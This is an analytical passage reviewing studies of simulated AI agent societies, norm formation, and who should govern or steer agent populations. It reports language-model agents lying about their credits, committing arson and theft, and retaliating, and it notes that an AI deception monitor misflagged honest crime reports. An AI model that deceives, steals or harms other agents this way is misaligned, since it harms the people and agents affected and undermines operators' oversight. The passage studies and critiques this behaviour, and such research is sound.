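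Each model apparently produced the same kind of society in every run. If the agents in each world had developed their own norms, some Grok worlds should have turned out peaceful and some Claude worlds violent. The differences between worlds therefore look more like trained habits than norms that could have developed differently.

Akkil and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 70,489 actions for deception, then compared every flagged action with the town's records, such as credit balances and votes. Only 12 of the 28 flagged actions in the mixed world and 5 of the 16 in the Gemini world turned out to be deceptive. Some of the false alarms were accurate complaints about real thefts and fires, which the model had misclassified as fabricated. A moderation system that relied on these flags would have punished agents for reporting crimes.

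The Claude world had the most confirmed flags of any world, with 18. Nearly all were for appeals for help from agents that said they had no credits left when records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues set aside another 11 flags for false claims that agents spread as part of declared experiments.

The comparison is less unfavorable to Claude than it looks. One lie told to five agents counts as five flags, and all 29 Claude flags came from about six episodes. The Claude world also ran for 15 days with ten living agents, while the Grok world's four deceptions came in a few days, so the daily rates are about the same. It is also unclear whether the agents knew of a rule against lying. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the prohibitions reproduced in their appendix cover only violence, theft and arson. The result still shows that an operator who counts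 only crimes can miss a harmful habit in a population that looks orderly.

Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world with only Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding agents around them restrained them. That may be so, but the first figure comes from ten Grok agents and the second from three, whose roles differed from those of most of the ten. In the mixed world, Gemini agents served as conflict mediator and resource strategist, two roles involved in the early violence in the Grok world. It would be fairer to compare the same three roles in both worlds.

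The Claude agents moved the other way, from no violations to three in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three on or after day 10, by which time a Gemini agent named Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora, then stole from Flora twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift". *Emergence World*, a blog post by Emergence AI, the company behind the project, goes further and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Three acts of retaliation against one arsonist are weak evidence for that. Retaliation is also one way agents maintain norms, so Kade may have been enforcing the rule against arson, even though it broke other rules to do so. If Kade had broken rules at the same rate in the Claude world, there would still have been a 26% chance of no violations in the 1,826 actions it took there.

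Two Gemini agents, Flora and another named Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations. The number of crimes rose quickly and then leveled off, which Akkil and colleagues say could be a sign of growing restraint. The blog post offers a simpler explanation, since it puts the leveling off at the time when seven of the ten agents died. It also reports that the agents voted to remove Mira, who cast the deciding vote. (The post counts 352 crimes in the mixed world instead of 237. The paper's counts rest on logged uses of specific tools, but they aren't fully consistent either. One table lists 28 arsons by Flora, and an appendix says 56.)

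*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gives better evidence that peers can restrain an agent. In its public goods game, Qwen agents contributed nothing when they played only with one another. In groups of five different models with an elected manager who could enforce contributions, Qwen agents always cooperated and gave 19 of their 20 tokens on average. Agents saw only anonymous labels, so they must have responded to the other agents' behavior rather than their model identities.

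The manager accounts for some of this. Groups of only Grok and Qwen, which both defect on their own, cooperated 88% of the time under a manager, although there was no cooperative majority to copy. Without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds, but peers could restrain only so many defectors. An operator who mixes models should find that limit by adding defectors one at a time, with enforcement switched off.

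### Who decides which norms are good

The tests can show that a price agreement costs customers money, but not whether the sellers' gain could justify it. Somebody has to make that judgment, most obviously the operator, the agents or the people the norm affects.

The operator has the most information, can act fastest, and is the easiest party for a court or regulator to hold responsible. There is little reason to consult others about conventions that affect only the operator, such as a file format. But an operator often profits from the norm it is supposed to judge. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high.

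Letting agents vote on their rules has some appeal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) draws on social contract theory, in which members form a society by accepting shared constraints. Agents may also find a rule easier to keep if they voted for it, as the villages that voted on fishing policies suggest.

Such votes provide little legitimacy, though. Ten copies of one model are closer to one opinion than to ten, and whoever writes the prompt can change all ten votes. In the Claude world, 98% of the votes on 58 proposals were in favor. This is partly an artifact of the voting rule, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author supported it. Agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so several agents probably never voted on most laws. But they also passed at least a dozen laws on the first day, which left little time for debate.

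Votes among agents may also hide disagreements that people would have. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) had groups of AI agents repeat an experiment in which people chose a principle for distributing income. Both people and agents favored maximizing total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off, but the agents' choices were much more concentrated on that principle. A vote among agents could therefore leave out a minority view that deserves a hearing.

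Agents' votes are a poor test of whether a norm is beneficial, because the people a norm harms usually aren't members of the population. Sellers' agents, for example, would unanimously approve an agreement to fix prices. An operator can use their votes to learn which rules the agents are likely to follow, but not which rules are fair to customers.

That leaves the people affected, who have the best claim to decide because they bear the consequences. But it is hard to find them and give them a workable say. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) sets out when giving them that say is feasible. The community must have identifiable members with real disagreements to settle. The agent's effects must be significant but reversible, somebody must be able to verify the results, and the agent must operate repeatedly so that the community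 can correct its course. An agent that allocates a city's electricity fits these conditions well, while a general-purpose consumer agent fits them badly. Under the proposal, safety limits can override the community's wishes where a mistake could be catastrophic.

By these criteria, the people who depend on a lake could reasonably set the quota for the agents that fish it. The customers of an online marketplace are too many and too scattered to set rules for the agents there, so they need a regulator or consumer group to act for them.

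### The case that steering concentrates power

Anyone who can steer a large population of agents has power over the people those agents serve and deal with. Moltbook's control over its agents' instruction files is one example. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes an "advisor" pattern in which a leader-like system collects feedback from the agents, adjusts a group rule and broadcasts it back to them. Versions with a supervisory agent coordinate faster than those without one, but whoever controls the advisor also controls the group's rule.

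Steering is also harder to notice than an order. A seller's agent that receives an instruction to keep prices high can show it to its owner or to a court. If the operator changes which past prices the agents can see, prices may rise without any written instruction to raise them. Once the agents expect one another to keep prices high, the norm may remain even after the operator reverses the change.

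*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) illustrates the effect of speed with an example in which a powerful company's AI secures permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond through democratic means. Every step in such a case could be legal.

No platform is neutral, because its payoffs, its memory limit and the order in which it lists options all influence which norms form. An operator who declines to steer leaves the outcome to the model's biases, or to the first group that brings enough committed agents. "Don't steer" is therefore not a coherent demand, but this doesn't give the operator a right to choose the norms alone. Because some influence is unavoidable, the people subject to it have more reason to want to see and contest it.

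Another reply is to limit platforms' power over agents instead of abolishing it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes three principles for how platforms should treat agents. People should ordinarily be able to use services through agents they have authorized. Agents should disclose whom they act for and why, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. A platform that restricts agents should have to point to a concrete or reasonably expected harm.

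These principles concern access to websites, but they carry over to steering fairly well. A platform could publish every change to its instructions, rankings and penalties, and the reason for it, and notify owners before it takes effect. Outside researchers could then repeat the disturbance tests and look for harm to people the platform has no incentive to protect. An attacker who knows exactly how a reputation score works can exploit it more easily, so a platform could reasonably give such details only to an auditor. The platform also needs to be able to act before explaining when agents are causing serious damage, provided that the emergency measure expires unless somebody outside the company approves it.

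*Full-Stack Alignment* suggests keeping up with rapid change by using AI systems that learn what people value and predict how they would respond to new situations. This could help when a decision can't wait for a public vote. But those systems would themselves be agents with a developer, a prompt and an operator, and whoever controlled them could influence what they reported as the public's view. It would be safer to let them quickly object to a change and pause it than to let them approve one on the public's behalf, since a mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than a mistaken approval.
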